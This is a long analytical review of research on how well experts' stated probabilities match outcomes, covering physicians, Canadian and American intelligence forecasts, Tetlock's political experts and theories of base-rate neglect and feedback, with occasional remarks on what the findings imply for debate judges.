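Doctors' treatment decisions cannot show whether the probabilities they state reflect belief or caution. Suppose two doctors hold the same beliefs about every patient. One states a probability of 20% for a patient and treats anyone above 6%. The other multiplies the odds by 15.8, so states 80% for the same patient, and treats anyone above 50%. They will treat exactly the same people. Christensen-Szalanski and colleagues found that most physicians seemed to act on such a threshold, but that the thresholds differed widely.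 Some of that variation could come from doctors building different amounts of caution into the probabilities they state.

Two findings suggest that caution is not the whole explanation. In the experiment on base rates, physicians gave nearly the same answer whatever the base rate. If they had only been adding caution to sound estimates, their answers would have been higher when the disease was more common. Dawson also reports that experienced physicians estimated an average 62% chance of strep throat in adults with sore throats, when only 8% had it. Missing strep throat in an adult is seldom disastrous, so fear of missing it should not produce one of the largest errors in the literature.

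I think both explanations are partly right, in proportions that probably differ between diseases. Which explanation applies matters when choosing judges, because the remedies differ. A cautious doctor might give a much better number if asked separately how likely the disease is and whether to treat it. Dawson cites work by Gigerenzer suggesting that it also helps to ask about frequencies, such as how many of 100 similar patients would have the disease. Neither change would do much for a doctor who really believes the 90%. A debate judge could make the same mistake as the cautious doctor, overstating the chance that a program is unsafe because approving an unsafe program seems worse than rejecting a good one.

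### Whether calibration follows feedback within medicine

The studies that Dawson reviews allow a rough test of the premise that feedback separates well-calibrated experts from the rest:

| Judgement | Do doctors usually learn the result? | Discrimination (ROC area) | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strep throat in adults | Only if someone takes a throat culture | 0.67 | Much too high |
| Pneumonia in outpatients | Only if someone orders an X-ray | 0.73 | Much too high |
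| Survival of seriously ill patients for two or six months | Clear, but late | 0.78 | Deaths overestimated |
| Death in intensive care | Yes, within days or weeks | 0.83–0.90 | Variable |
| Heart attack in emergency patients with chest pain | Often, within days | 0.87 | Generally good, but too high between 30% and 70% |

Calibration is generally better where doctors learn the results, as the premise predicts. Doctors are much worse calibrated when they diagnose outpatients than when they make predictions in hospital. But the settings with better calibration also tend to have better discrimination, so the better-calibrated judgements may simply be easier. The settings also differ in stakes, base rates and doctors' specialties.

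Strep throat doesn't fit the premise well. A throat culture gives a clear answer within a day or two, about as quickly as a forecaster learns whether it rained, yet doctors' estimates were among the worst in the table. They may have taken too few cultures to notice their errors, or cultured only the patients they suspected of having strep. The variable results from intensive care are harder to explain this way, because doctors there all learn which patients died. Clear outcomes were not enough to ensure good calibration among these doctors, just as they were not enough among amateur bridge players.

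Winkler and Poses provide the cleanest comparison because their four groups of physicians judged the same patients. Case difficulty, the base rate and the wait for results were identical, and the groups differed mainly in experience and training. The most experienced physicians had seen many more patients live or die, and they were better at distinguishing patients who would live from those who would die. But the least experienced were also reasonably well calibrated, and they must have become so without a long record of past results.

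## Official forecasts and personal opinions: intelligence analysts

Intelligence analysts also have a reputation for poor calibration, and their conditions for learning look even worse than doctors'. They may wait a year to see whether an event happens, people can then disagree about whether it did, and few agencies track the accuracy of forecasts. Yet two researchers who checked a large set of analysts' official forecasts found that the probabilities matched events fairly well. The analysts' main error was underconfidence.

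### Six years of Canadian forecasts

The Intelligence Assessment Secretariat writes reports on foreign affairs for senior officials in the Canadian government. From 2005 to 2011, analysts in its Middle East and Africa Division gave the probabilities of their forecasts as numbers from 0 to 10 in the internal versions of their reports, but left the numbers out of the finished versions. For example, they gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war in the next six months.

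Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, collected forecasts from 15 analysts and had two experts from outside the division determine the outcomes. Both experts checked the same 50 forecasts and agreed on 90% of them. The main analysis covers 1,514 forecasts that had a numerical probability and a clear outcome.

The analysts' forecasts were on the correct side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for always quoting the base rate, which gives a skill score of 69%. That is more than twice the average that Murphy and Winkler found for rain forecasts at the National Weather Service. The analysts' ROC area was 0.94, higher than for doctors predicting deaths in intensive care. The analysts may have had easier questions than the weather forecasters or the doctors, but their forecasts were clearly better than chance.

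The analysts' calibration was good but not excellent. Their calibration index, which is the calibration penalty in the Brier score, was 0.016. Its square root gives a typical gap of about 13 percentage points between the stated probability and the share of events that happened. Weather forecasters in 1967–68 had gaps of 3 to 5 points.

Most of the analysts' gap came from underconfidence. On average, their probabilities were 7.6 points too close to 50%. Mandel and Barnes found that a simple rule, which included reading 75% as 90%, 90% as certain and 10% as impossible, cut the typical gap from 12.7 points to 4.6. They tested the rule on the same forecasts they had used to choose it, so it would probably do worse on new ones. They advised other agencies not to copy it without first studying their own records.

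These analysts were most underconfident on hard questions, where people are usually most overconfident. Their median underconfidence was 10.6 points on forecasts that experts rated harder and 4.4 points on easier ones. It was also larger on forecasts that mattered more to policymakers (7.1 points) than on those that mattered less (4.4 points).

Senior analysts were better than junior ones at telling likely events from unlikely ones, with an ROC area of 0.951 against 0.909, but they were no less underconfident.

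The result held up in later Canadian work. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017) covers 3,622 forecasts, of which researchers could score 2,013. The analysts had expressed these forecasts in words such as "likely", which the researchers converted to numbers. The analysts were again very well calibrated but underconfident. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about ten years of this research and found the same pattern whether or not analysts had used numbers. They also found that forecasts in words are considerably less accurate when readers decide for themselves what the words mean.

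### Officials answering a survey

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about a different group. He surveyed 1,894 national security officials at four military colleges and defence schools in Canada, Europe and the United States. They came from more than forty NATO member and partner countries. Only some were intelligence analysts. Military officers made up 73% of the sample, and the civilians included diplomats, intelligence agency staff and other officials.

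Each official judged 30 to 40 statements, which gave Friedman 63,130 judgements in all. Most statements were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Friedman told participants not to look up the answers.

Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have got by always saying 50%. About two-thirds of them scored worse than 0.250, and 96% would have improved their scores by being less certain about every answer.

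The statements these officials thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence hurt their accuracy more than this knowledge helped it. Someone using their answers would have done better to ignore the probabilities and use only the officials' ranking of the statements.

Professional experience in national security did not seem to help with calibration. Friedman compared the officials with 775 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and with the volunteers in the Good Judgment Project:

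| Stated probability | True, officials | True, Mechanical Turk | True, Good Judgment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

The comparison with Mechanical Turk respondents is fairer, because they took the same survey as one of the officials' classes. Good Judgment Project volunteers forecast different events, could look things up and could revise their answers for months, so their better figures don't show that they were better judges than the officials.

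Two checks make it unlikely that the survey's format caused the overconfidence. Some officials answered in words instead of numbers, and the statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time. Others made forecasts, which Friedman scored later, and officials were even more overconfident about these than about current facts.

Officials also tended to assign too high a probability to whichever statement they were shown. For example, Friedman asked some of them whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others whether ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to such pairs should add up to about 100%, but they added up to 110%, and the total was above 100% for 244 of the 280 questions. A debate judge with the same tendency would favour whichever debater phrased the subclaim, and an examiner could detect this by asking half the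 judges about the opposite claim.

Friedman also tested a way to reduce overconfidence. At the start of some surveys, randomly chosen officials spent about two minutes reading that earlier groups had been overconfident, with a calibration curve to show it. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the other officials. Average confidence in the answer they favoured fell from about 78% to 73%, and this drop accounted for about nine-tenths of the improvement in score.

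The briefing described other people's errors, so officials did not need a record of their own to benefit from it. But even after reading it, they did worse on average than someone who always said 50%.

### American reports

Studies of official American forecasts give less favourable results than the Canadian ones. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, took 99 questions from 41 well-regarded intelligence reports, each the joint work of analysts from several agencies. The reports did not contain numerical probabilities, so five experienced analysts who had not written them read them and estimated what probability each report implied. Stastny and Lehner grouped these estimates into five ranges:

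| Middle of the range | Questions | Share of events that happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19 | 21% |
| 30% | 29 | 3% |
| 50% | 22 | 9% |
| 70% | 24 | 33% |
| 90% | 5 | 60% |

These estimates were poorly calibrated, with an index of 0.097, or a typical gap of about 31 points. In most ranges, events happened less often than the estimates implied. Only about 18 of the 99 events happened, while the estimates averaged roughly 43%. This isn't simple overconfidence, because the estimates in the 30% range were too close to one half, and those in the 70% range were on the wrong side of it.

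The researchers may have contributed to this by turning vague passages into precise questions. In their invented example, a report warns that a country faces a greater risk of widespread violence, and the matching question is whether fighting between two groups will kill at least 100 people in a week. A reader could easily give such a specific event too high a probability. However, 28 of the questions kept the reports' vaguer wording, and the estimates for those were no more accurate.

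It is also unclear whose calibration the study measured. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, reanalysed the data and found a correlation of 0.52 between what readers believed before opening a report and what they thought it implied. On 22 of the 83 questions where two or more readers assessed the same report, their estimates differed by at least 50 points.

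Mandel also found that the readers' own forecasts were more accurate (Brier score 0.194) than their estimates of what the reports implied (0.252). He thinks that translating a long report into one number adds error, and that it is hard to blame that error on the people who wrote the report. This seems right, so the study provides little evidence about whether the original analysts were calibrated.

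Older American forecasts supply the clearest case of official overconfidence. National Intelligence Estimates are joint assessments by the US intelligence agencies, and from the 1950s a board under Sherman Kent was responsible for them. Miller (2022), in the online appendix to *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, scored the estimates from 1957 to 1966 on whether foreign countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. He found 199 testable judgements:

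| Probability that the wording implied | Share true, 1957–58 | Share true, 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 35% of 17 | 76% of 33 |
| 95% | 80% of 5 | 82% of 11 |
| 100% | 43% of 14 | 94% of 31 |

In the 1950s, the agencies wrongly expected several countries, including Canada, Sweden and Japan, to seek nuclear weapons. By 1960 their forecasts had become much more accurate and much better calibrated.

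Miller attributes the change to learning and tests several other explanations. President Kennedy gave nuclear proliferation more attention, but he took office after the estimates had improved. Turnover on the board is unlikely to explain the change, since most members in 1958 were still there in 1960. The new spy satellites mostly photographed countries other than those for which the estimates improved. The agencies' language had not become vaguer either, since the share of judgements too vague to test was slightly higher in the 1950s.

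Calibration feedback is an unlikely explanation too. The estimates normally looked ten years ahead, so most of the 1957 forecasts had not reached their deadlines when the improvement appeared. However, analysts could have noticed sooner that they had misjudged a country's current intentions. The improvement was also concentrated in forecasts about countries that the agencies had made intelligence targets in 1958, where the average Brier score fell from 0.520 to 0.065. This suggests analysts improved mainly by learning more about those countries, although they also had the most room to improve there.

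### Political experts

Some of intelligence analysts' reputation probably comes from a study of other experts. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political and economic experts for almost 20 years. According to Collins's summary, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, the experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election.

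Tetlock's experts did better than undergraduates but barely better than giving each outcome a one-in-three chance. They did no better in their own field than outside it, and more years of experience did not help. But "foxes", who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories, were better calibrated and discriminated better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything.

Tetlock's experts also show that people can see results and learn little from them. When an outcome surprised them, the foxes changed their beliefs about 59% as much as probability theory required, and the hedgehogs about 19%. Many also showed hindsight bias, remembering that they had given the actual outcome a higher probability than they had.

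Yet the experts' calibration was not much worse than the Canadian analysts'. Stastny and Lehner list the indexes from several studies, from which the typical gaps follow:

| Forecasts | Calibration index | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian analysts, Mandel and Barnes | 0.016 | 13 points |
| Tetlock's experts | 0.025 | 16 points |
| US prediction market, same 99 questions | 0.047 | 22 points |
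| US reports, as five readers understood them | 0.097 | 31 points |

The larger difference was in discrimination. According to Mandel and Barnes, the analysts' forecasts accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes, while those of Tetlock's best forecasters accounted for about 20%. The analysts were also underconfident, while Tetlock's experts were overconfident.

### Why the results conflict

One likely reason is that Friedman measured quick personal opinions, whereas Mandel and Barnes measured official forecasts. A Canadian analyst drafted each forecast, a manager reviewed it, and colleagues often commented. Friedman's officials answered alone, in one sitting and without research. He describes his results as a measure of intuition, and argues that intuition still matters because first impressions influence later analysis and many decisions leave no time for analysis.

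Review could improve forecasts by catching weak arguments and bringing in information that one person lacks. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the American estimates of 1957–58 also went through extensive review and were badly overconfident. Analysts who work alone are not always overconfident, either. Those in Kelly and Mandel's course were underconfident on one of the two kinds of question they answered.

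Accountability is another possible explanation. Mandel and Barnes point out that analysts have to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical officials, while Tetlock's experts knew that researchers would analyse their answers anonymously and in bulk. They cite a 1987 experiment by Tetlock and Kim in which accountability reduced overconfidence in predictions about people's personalities. The analysts' greater caution on important forecasts is also consistent with this explanation, since mistakes on those would bring the most criticism.

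The evidence for this is indirect, however. Nobody compared the same analysts with and without accountability, and importance and difficulty together accounted for only about an eighth of the variation in underconfidence. Policymakers never saw the numerical probabilities, so only people inside the organisation could have held analysts accountable for them.

The effect of accountability may also depend on which mistake people expect to be blamed for. An agency that fears missing a new nuclear power may overstate the danger, much as a doctor may overstate the chance of pneumonia. This could help explain the estimates of 1957–58, which were written by people accountable to the highest levels of government. The Canadian analysts showed no such bias, as their average probability was within one percentage point of the share of events that happened. Having to justify their probabilities might make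 debate judges more cautious, but only if they expected as much criticism for wrongly accepting a claim as for wrongly rejecting one.

Mandel and Barnes excluded the roughly 20% of numerical forecasts whose outcomes were ambiguous, usually because the analyst had described the event too vaguely for anyone to tell whether it had happened. This could make the analysts look better than they were if their vaguest forecasts were also their worst.

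This cannot account for much of the difference from Friedman's result. When Mandel and Barnes gave the ambiguous forecasts partial scores, the Brier score rose only from 0.074 to 0.090. When they treated forecasts with words such as "could" and "might" as 50%, it was 0.097. Even if all 381 ambiguous forecasts had scored 0.25, the overall score would have been about 0.11, far below the officials' 0.280.

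The excluded forecasts matter more for debate. In the later Canadian research, 44% of the forecasts could not be scored, so the good results apply only to claims that someone could eventually settle, which many of the subclaims that worry debate researchers are not.

The choice of questions probably explains more. Friedman, Tetlock, and Stastny and Lehner chose the questions for their studies, while the Canadian analysts wrote their own forecasts. Their managers and readers influenced the topics, but an analyst who was unsure about an event could leave it out or write that it "might" happen. About 16% of the forecasts were worded too vaguely to be given a number, and few of the rest were between 40% and 60%.

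Mandel and Barnes interpret the shortage of middling forecasts as a sign that analysts try to be informative, because analysts who only wanted to play it safe would often have said 50%. Analysts would also make few middling forecasts if they mostly forecast when they already had a clear view.

A record can also look good because it contains many safe forecasts. *On the Accuracy*, an archived CIA article about National Intelligence Estimates, argues for scoring only the important judgements but acknowledges that people will disagree about which those are. The later Canadian study separately examined "key judgements", the conclusions that analysts put at the front of a report. These were as accurate as the others, which suggests that trivial forecasts did not inflate the results. But analysts chose the key judgements too, so this does not show how accurate they would be on questions chosen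 by someone else.

Difficulty is not a full explanation either. The Canadian analysts were more underconfident on harder questions, the opposite of what we would expect if easy questions had caused their underconfidence. Stastny and Lehner suspect that their questions were unusually hard, but they did not measure this. Mandel proposed a better test, in which analysts working as usual and prediction market traders would answer the same questions. Adding a quick survey of the same analysts would show how much of the difference comes from review and how much from the questions.

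A debate judge may have time to read and think, as the analysts did, but must assess a claim someone else chose, as Friedman's officials did. The judge also can't leave a hard subclaim out of the report.

### Whether the analysts needed feedback

The Canadian result is a serious problem for the claim that rapid, unambiguous feedback is necessary for good calibration. The outcomes of the analysts' forecasts came slowly, many were ambiguous, and no one routinely scored the forecasts. The analysts were still far better calibrated than the outpatient doctors who estimated the chance of pneumonia.

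The analysts did get some feedback, since they followed their regions for a living and would usually have learned whether a president they expected to win had won. Barnes may also have told them how accurate they were. In Policy Options, a Canadian policy magazine, Mandel recalls that Barnes was already tracking forecast outcomes for quality control when the two met. If Barnes shared his findings with the analysts, they had more feedback than most of their profession. So the study shows only that people can become calibrated without rapid, clear results, not that they can do so without ever learning results.

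Lack of scoring also can't explain why the two groups erred in opposite directions. Friedman reports that the idea of measuring this kind of accuracy was new to every class he surveyed. The officials and the Canadian analysts therefore both worked without regular scores, but only the officials were overconfident. Good scoring doesn't guarantee good calibration either. Traders in the American prediction market received clear results on their questions and had a worse calibration index than the Canadian analysts, though they probably faced harder questions.

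Feedback might still have improved the analysts' forecasts. Years of experience had not removed their underconfidence, and a calibration curve would have shown them that events they called 90% likely almost always happened. But they would have needed feedback that could raise their confidence as well as lower it. A warning about overconfidence like Friedman's, which helped the officials, would probably have made the analysts' forecasts worse.

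## Predictability and base rates as a rival explanation

The blackjack dealers got quick, clear results and stayed poorly calibrated, while the Canadian analysts were well calibrated without such feedback. How predictable and how common the events are may matter more than feedback. Rain and pneumonia probably differ in both respects, so a weather forecaster and a doctor who reasoned alike, and learned equally little from their results, could still have very different calibration curves.

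### Fields that can teach their experts

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that some researchers found experts impressive and others found them poor because the two groups had studied different kinds of work. Decision researchers had mostly studied experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had mostly studied experts in fields such as physics, where the subject matter is stable.

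*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) summarises Shanteau's two lists of professions. He found real skill among livestock judges, astronomers, chess masters, accountants and grain inspectors, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Experts in the skilled professions tended to face predictable, repetitive problems, and they could get feedback and use decision aids. Feedback is only one of these advantages, and they tend to occur together, as they do in weather forecasting.

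In Fergus Bolger and George Wright's 1994 theory, which Wright and colleagues restate, people give poor probabilities when they lack knowledge, when they are asked for the number in an unsuitable form, or when the task is hard to learn. How easily a task can be learned depends on the complexity of the information, on whether the events follow from some underlying model, and above all on outcome feedback. The form of the question does seem to matter, since 29 of 36 students in one forecasting study were better calibrated when they gave probabilities than when they gave odds. Knowing the laws of probability may matter less. A study of people judging snooker found no link between how far their probabilities broke those laws and how badly calibrated they were.

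The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished "kind" learning environments, where results are a fair guide to the quality of a judgement, from "wicked" ones, where people learn the wrong lesson from results. Kahneman and Klein retell his example of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for spotting which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, without washing his hands in between. The results were clear and confirmed his hunches because he was giving the patients typhoid.

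Kahneman was known for documenting errors in judgement and Klein for studying the skill of fire commanders, but they agreed that people develop trustworthy intuitions only if the environment is regular enough to offer valid clues and they have enough practice to learn them. Bridge meets these conditions despite the luck of the deal, because players get better at finding favourable bets with practice. Stock pickers lack valid clues because the price already reflects any useful public information.

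On this view, feedback and predictability work together. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler likewise argue that people learn from experience when feedback is immediate and accurate, and that such feedback requires a predictable task.

### Skill and calibration can come apart

Shanteau, Hogarth, and Kahneman and Klein mainly explain why experts are accurate. Of the theories discussed here, only Bolger and Wright's is about whether stated probabilities match results. The difference matters because calibration can be easy even in a field where skill is impossible.

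Kahneman's experience as a young psychologist in the Israeli army shows how. He assessed candidates for officer training, and the training school's statistics showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value. He could not have picked out the best candidates, but, like judge A in the first section, he could have been perfectly calibrated by always quoting the base rate. Even after seeing this summary of his results, he felt as sure as before that he understood each candidate, a feeling he named the "illusion of validity". This account is one man's recollection.

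Experts can also be skilled but poorly calibrated. Wright and colleagues cite a 1923 study of maize judges as an example of poor calibration, although Shanteau put grain inspectors and livestock judges among the skilled professions. The comparison is loose because these are different jobs, but Kahneman and Klein give a reason to expect such cases. People feel sure when their information fits together, even if it is flimsy, so several weak signs that agree can make them very confident.

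A whole profession is also too broad a category for these theories. Kahneman and Klein note that auditors do better with accounts receivable than with signs of fraud, and that weather forecasters do better with rain and temperature than with hail. Intelligence analysts are on Shanteau's list of poor performers, yet the Canadian analysts' official forecasts were very accurate.

### Judging the case and neglecting the base rate

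Koehler, Brenner and Griffin (2002), in *The Calibration of Expert Judgment*, compared the probabilities that experts gave in their work in medicine, law, business, sport and weather forecasting. To explain the experts' calibration, they argued that people judge how strong the evidence is in the case before them and turn that impression into a probability. They argued that people largely neglect facts about the whole set of cases, in particular the base rate and how well this kind of evidence predicts the result.

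Suppose a certain kind of evidence appears for 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, and a judge gives every claim with this evidence a 90% chance of being true. The table shows this judge's results on three sets of 1,000 claims.

| Base rate | True claims with the evidence | False claims with the evidence | Share true when the judge says 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
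| 2% | 18 | 98 | 16% |

The judge is perfectly calibrated in the first set and badly overconfident in the last, despite reasoning the same way in both. The evidence separates true claims from false ones equally well in all three sets, so the judge's ability has not changed. Someone who saw only the first set would conclude that the judge had learned well from experience.

A judge who says 10% when the evidence is missing is right at a base rate of 50%. At a base rate of 2%, only 2 of the 884 claims with missing evidence are true, so 10% is also much too high. A low base rate therefore makes a judge's probabilities too high across the whole scale, and a high base rate makes them too low.

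Predictability has a different effect. Suppose half the claims are true, but a piece of evidence turns up for 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones. It may impress the judge as much as stronger evidence would, but it justifies only 60% confidence. A judge who keeps saying 90% when the evidence is present and 10% when it is absent will be overconfident at both ends of the scale. When the evidence is better than the judge realises, the judge will be underconfident.

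Brenner, Griffin and Koehler (2012), in *A Case-Based Model of Probability and Pricing Judgments*, put the theory into an equation:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + bC

Here P is the stated probability and C is the strength of the evidence in the case being judged. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which is 0 when P is 50%, positive above that and negative below it. a sets the probability when the evidence is neutral, and b sets how far the evidence moves it. A calibrated judge changes a to suit the base rate and b to suit the predictability of the events, but in the purest form of the theory, people change neither.

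In the table's example, the right values of a are 0, −2.2 and −3.9 for base rates of 50%, 10% and 2%. Adding ln 9, or 2.2, for the evidence gives totals of 2.2, 0 and −1.7, which correspond to probabilities of 90%, 50% and 16%. A judge who starts from 0 regardless of the base rate ends at 90% in all three cases.

Åstebro and Koehler (2007), in *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*, report that the comparison of experts at work found the errors this theory predicts. The experts gave probabilities that were too high where base rates were low and too low where base rates were high. They were also overconfident where events were hard to predict and underconfident where events were easy to predict.

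The theory also helps explain results that feedback alone does not. Physicians who gave a 90% chance of pneumonia were right about a fifth of the time, which fits the theory if about 3% of all their patients had pneumonia and they judged the evidence to favor it nine to one. The theory can also account for the NATO officials' overconfidence and the Canadian analysts' underconfidence, since the analysts' events were much more predictable. It does not explain why the analysts were most underconfident on their harder questions.

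But professions also differ in the feedback they get. To separate the two explanations, a study has to vary the base rate and keep the feedback the same.

### A market with instant results

Brenner and colleagues did this with business students and a simulated stock market. Each student saw 100 invented companies, one at a time, with a bar chart of each company's sales and costs at home and abroad. In one group, 57 students stated the probability that the company's share price would rise in the next quarter, and immediately learned whether it had. The researchers offered payment for accuracy on the last 80 companies.

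Different students had different markets. In some markets 30% of the companies rose, and in others 70% did. The charts also predicted the result better in some markets than in others.

The students learned the base rate. When the researchers asked them at the end how many of the 100 companies had risen, this group's answers averaged 34 in the 30% market and 76 in the 70% market. But the probabilities they had given along the way averaged 37.5% in the first market, which was too high, and 56.5% in the second, which was much too low.

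For a company whose sales equalled its costs, the right probability was about 17% in the weak market and 54% in the strong one. The students' typical answers, including those of a second group of 74 who set prices instead of stating probabilities, corresponded to about 31% and 41%. They adjusted for the market only about a quarter as much as they should have.

They made no clear adjustment for predictability. Where the charts predicted well, the value of b that fitted their answers was 0.64, but it should have been 0.89. Where the charts predicted less well, it was 0.60 and should have been 0.69.

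In another experiment, students set prices for 240 companies after a short practice session. They again remembered the base rate accurately, and this time they also noticed how predictable the market was. But their prices did not improve from the first 80 companies to the last 80, despite continued feedback.

These students had nearly all the conditions for good calibration in the standard account. The results were immediate and indisputable, and the companies were related items in Keren's sense, because the same clues applied to each one. The students learned what they could about the market from the results but mostly failed to use it when judging a single company.

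The experiment had no group without feedback, so the students might have done even worse without it. They also received only outcome feedback and did not see a calibration curve.

### Experts grading inventions

Åstebro and Koehler looked for the same error in experts doing their ordinary work at the Canadian Innovation Centre, which charged inventors to assess their ideas. An analyst rated each idea on 37 criteria, such as cost and likely demand, and gave it an overall grade from A to E. Colleagues then discussed the grade. An assessment usually took five to seven hours.

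The researchers traced 559 ideas from 1989 to 1993, of which 60, or 11%, had reached the market. The analysts' grades predicted this well, with 71% of ideas graded A reaching the market, compared with 24% for B, 20% for C, 4% for D and 1% for E. The analysts had poor feedback, mainly newspaper articles they happened to find about ideas they had assessed. They evidently did not need good feedback to discriminate well, although the centre's library of past reviews and its training probably helped.

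Åstebro and Koehler conclude that the analysts' probabilities were too high and too extreme, as the theory predicts. This conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the analysts never stated a probability. The researchers built a statistical model that estimated how likely an analyst was to give an idea an A, B or C, and treated that estimate as the analyst's probability of success.

But a C meant only that the inventor could go ahead on a limited scale and should expect modest returns. An analyst could give an idea a C while believing it had a one-in-five chance of reaching the market, which is how often such ideas did. The senior analyst's guess at the overall success rate, "less than 10%", was also close to the truth. The study is therefore good evidence about the analysts' discrimination but poor evidence about their calibration.

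The researchers recommend giving analysts a table of how often ideas with each grade have succeeded. An analyst who wanted to give a B would see that 24% of past B ideas had succeeded. The table would need regular updating. Between 1994 and 2001, only 2 of the 465 ideas the researchers traced received an A, and neither reached the market, although the old table would have put each one's chance of success at 71%.

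### The hard-easy effect

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and less overconfident, or even underconfident, on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Stone and Opel's students showed this effect on slides of artworks before any training.

Koehler and colleagues' theory explains this easily. If people respond to how strong the evidence seems rather than how reliable it is, their confidence will vary less than their accuracy. Someone whose confidence averages 75% on every set of questions will be overconfident on a set where they get 60% right and underconfident on one where they get 85% right.

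Part of the hard-easy effect can come from chance, however. Suppose 20 people each answer the same 100 questions, and every person has a 70% chance of being right on every question and says so. They are all perfectly calibrated, but luck will still make the share of right answers vary from question to question, typically by about 10 percentage points. If a researcher calls the half with the fewest right answers "hard" and the other half "easy", people will have got about 62% of the hard half right and 78% of the easy half. They will look overconfident on the hard questions and underconfident on the easy ones, by about 8 points each.

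Researchers can avoid this by using one group of people to sort the questions and another to answer them, as Stone and Opel did.

Random variation in people's answers also distorts calibration curves. Suppose a judge's considered confidence in each of a set of claims is 75%, and 75% of them are true, but the judge writes 65% on some days and 85% on others. The claims marked 85% will make the judge look overconfident, and those marked 65% underconfident. Wright and colleagues report that this kind of random error can explain much, but not all, of the miscalibration in the literature.

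This is sometimes a reason to doubt that people have a psychological bias, but it doesn't make the stated probabilities any safer to use. A person who acts on the 85% will still be wrong a quarter of the time. The remedy would differ, though, because averaging several people's judgements reduces random error but not a bias they share.

In *A model-based approach for the analysis of the calibration of probability judgments*, Budescu and Johnson (2011) show that the usual method of pooling many answers and counting how many were right can confuse the effects of different causes or give unstable figures. They recommend estimating the probabilities with a statistical model instead.

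### Questions chosen to mislead

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting argued in 1991 that much of the overconfidence in laboratory studies came from how researchers chose the questions. In their theory, someone who doesn't know which of two cities is larger might choose the one with a team in the top football league. If that city is larger in 90% of pairs where only one city has a team, the person should report 90% confidence, and will be calibrated on pairs picked at random.

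Quiz questions are rarely a random sample, because people who write them like surprising answers. Suppose the football rule works for 90 out of 100 pairs of cities, and a writer builds a quiz from all ten exceptions and only ten of the ordinary pairs. People who follow the rule will be 90% sure of their answers but right only 50% of the time. Their confidence is correct for the full set of pairs, but the writer has changed how often the rule works without telling them.

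Gigerenzer and colleagues tested this in Germany. People were overconfident on a set of general-knowledge questions, but not when they compared large German cities that the researchers had sampled at random.

Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky responded in 1992 with a study in which people judged which of two randomly chosen American states had the larger population, the higher voter turnout or the higher rate of high-school graduation. People were still overconfident, and strongly so where they knew little, as with graduation rates. Lyle Brenner, Derek Koehler and others also argued in 1996 that random sampling does not eliminate overconfidence. By contrast, a 2000 review by Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Henrik Olsson found that overconfidence was close to zero, on average, in studies that sampled general-knowledge questions representatively. The hard-easy effect also shrank greatly after they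 allowed for artefacts like those described above.

Question selection therefore seems to explain much of the overconfidence in quizzes, but less of it where people know almost nothing about the subject. It cannot explain poor calibration at work, because nobody selected the outpatient clinic's patients to mislead their doctors, and the Warsaw bridge players judged whatever contracts the bidding produced. The players were overconfident at both ends of the scale, as we would expect if they neglected predictability.

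The quiz example also differs from base-rate neglect in what the person could have known. A doctor can find out how common pneumonia is among her patients, but a person taking a quiz usually cannot find out how the writer chose the questions. A debate judge may have the same problem, because the debaters choose the subclaims.

### What remains for feedback to explain

Experiments support both explanations, so neither can fully replace the other. Stone and Opel kept the task the same and varied the feedback, which changed how overconfident their students were. Brenner and colleagues gave all their students the same feedback and varied the market, and the students' estimates went from an average of 7.5 points too high to 13.5 points too low.

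Comparing weather forecasters with physicians gives a rough idea of how much of the difference in their calibration is due to base rates and how much to learning from outcomes. If it rains about a fifth of the time, evidence that is nine times as likely before rain as before dry weather justifies a forecast of 69%. A forecaster who ignored the base rate and said 90% would be wrong by 21 points, while the clinic's physicians were wrong by about 70. A large part of this difference could arise even if neither profession had learned from its results.

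But the national forecasts of 1967–68 were much better calibrated than that, so the forecasters had somehow taken the base rate into account. Repeated results may have led them to do so, as may the starting figure they get from climate records and computer forecasts. The students in the simulated market saw results but had no such starting figure, and they used only about a quarter of what they had learned about the base rate. This suggests that the starting figure contributes more to forecasters' calibration than the usual explanation allows, although students with an hour of practice are a poor match for forecasters with years of it.

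Calibration feedback can correct the same error without anyone identifying its cause, but the correction works only for the set of claims that produced it. If the judge in the table learned to say 16% at a base rate of 2% and then moved to a set where half the claims are true, the judge would still say 16% about claims that are true 90% of the time.

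## Whether calibration carries over to new kinds of question

Experts who move to a new subject run the same risk of losing their calibration as a judge who moves to a new set of claims. How serious the risk is depends on what they carry over from their old subject.

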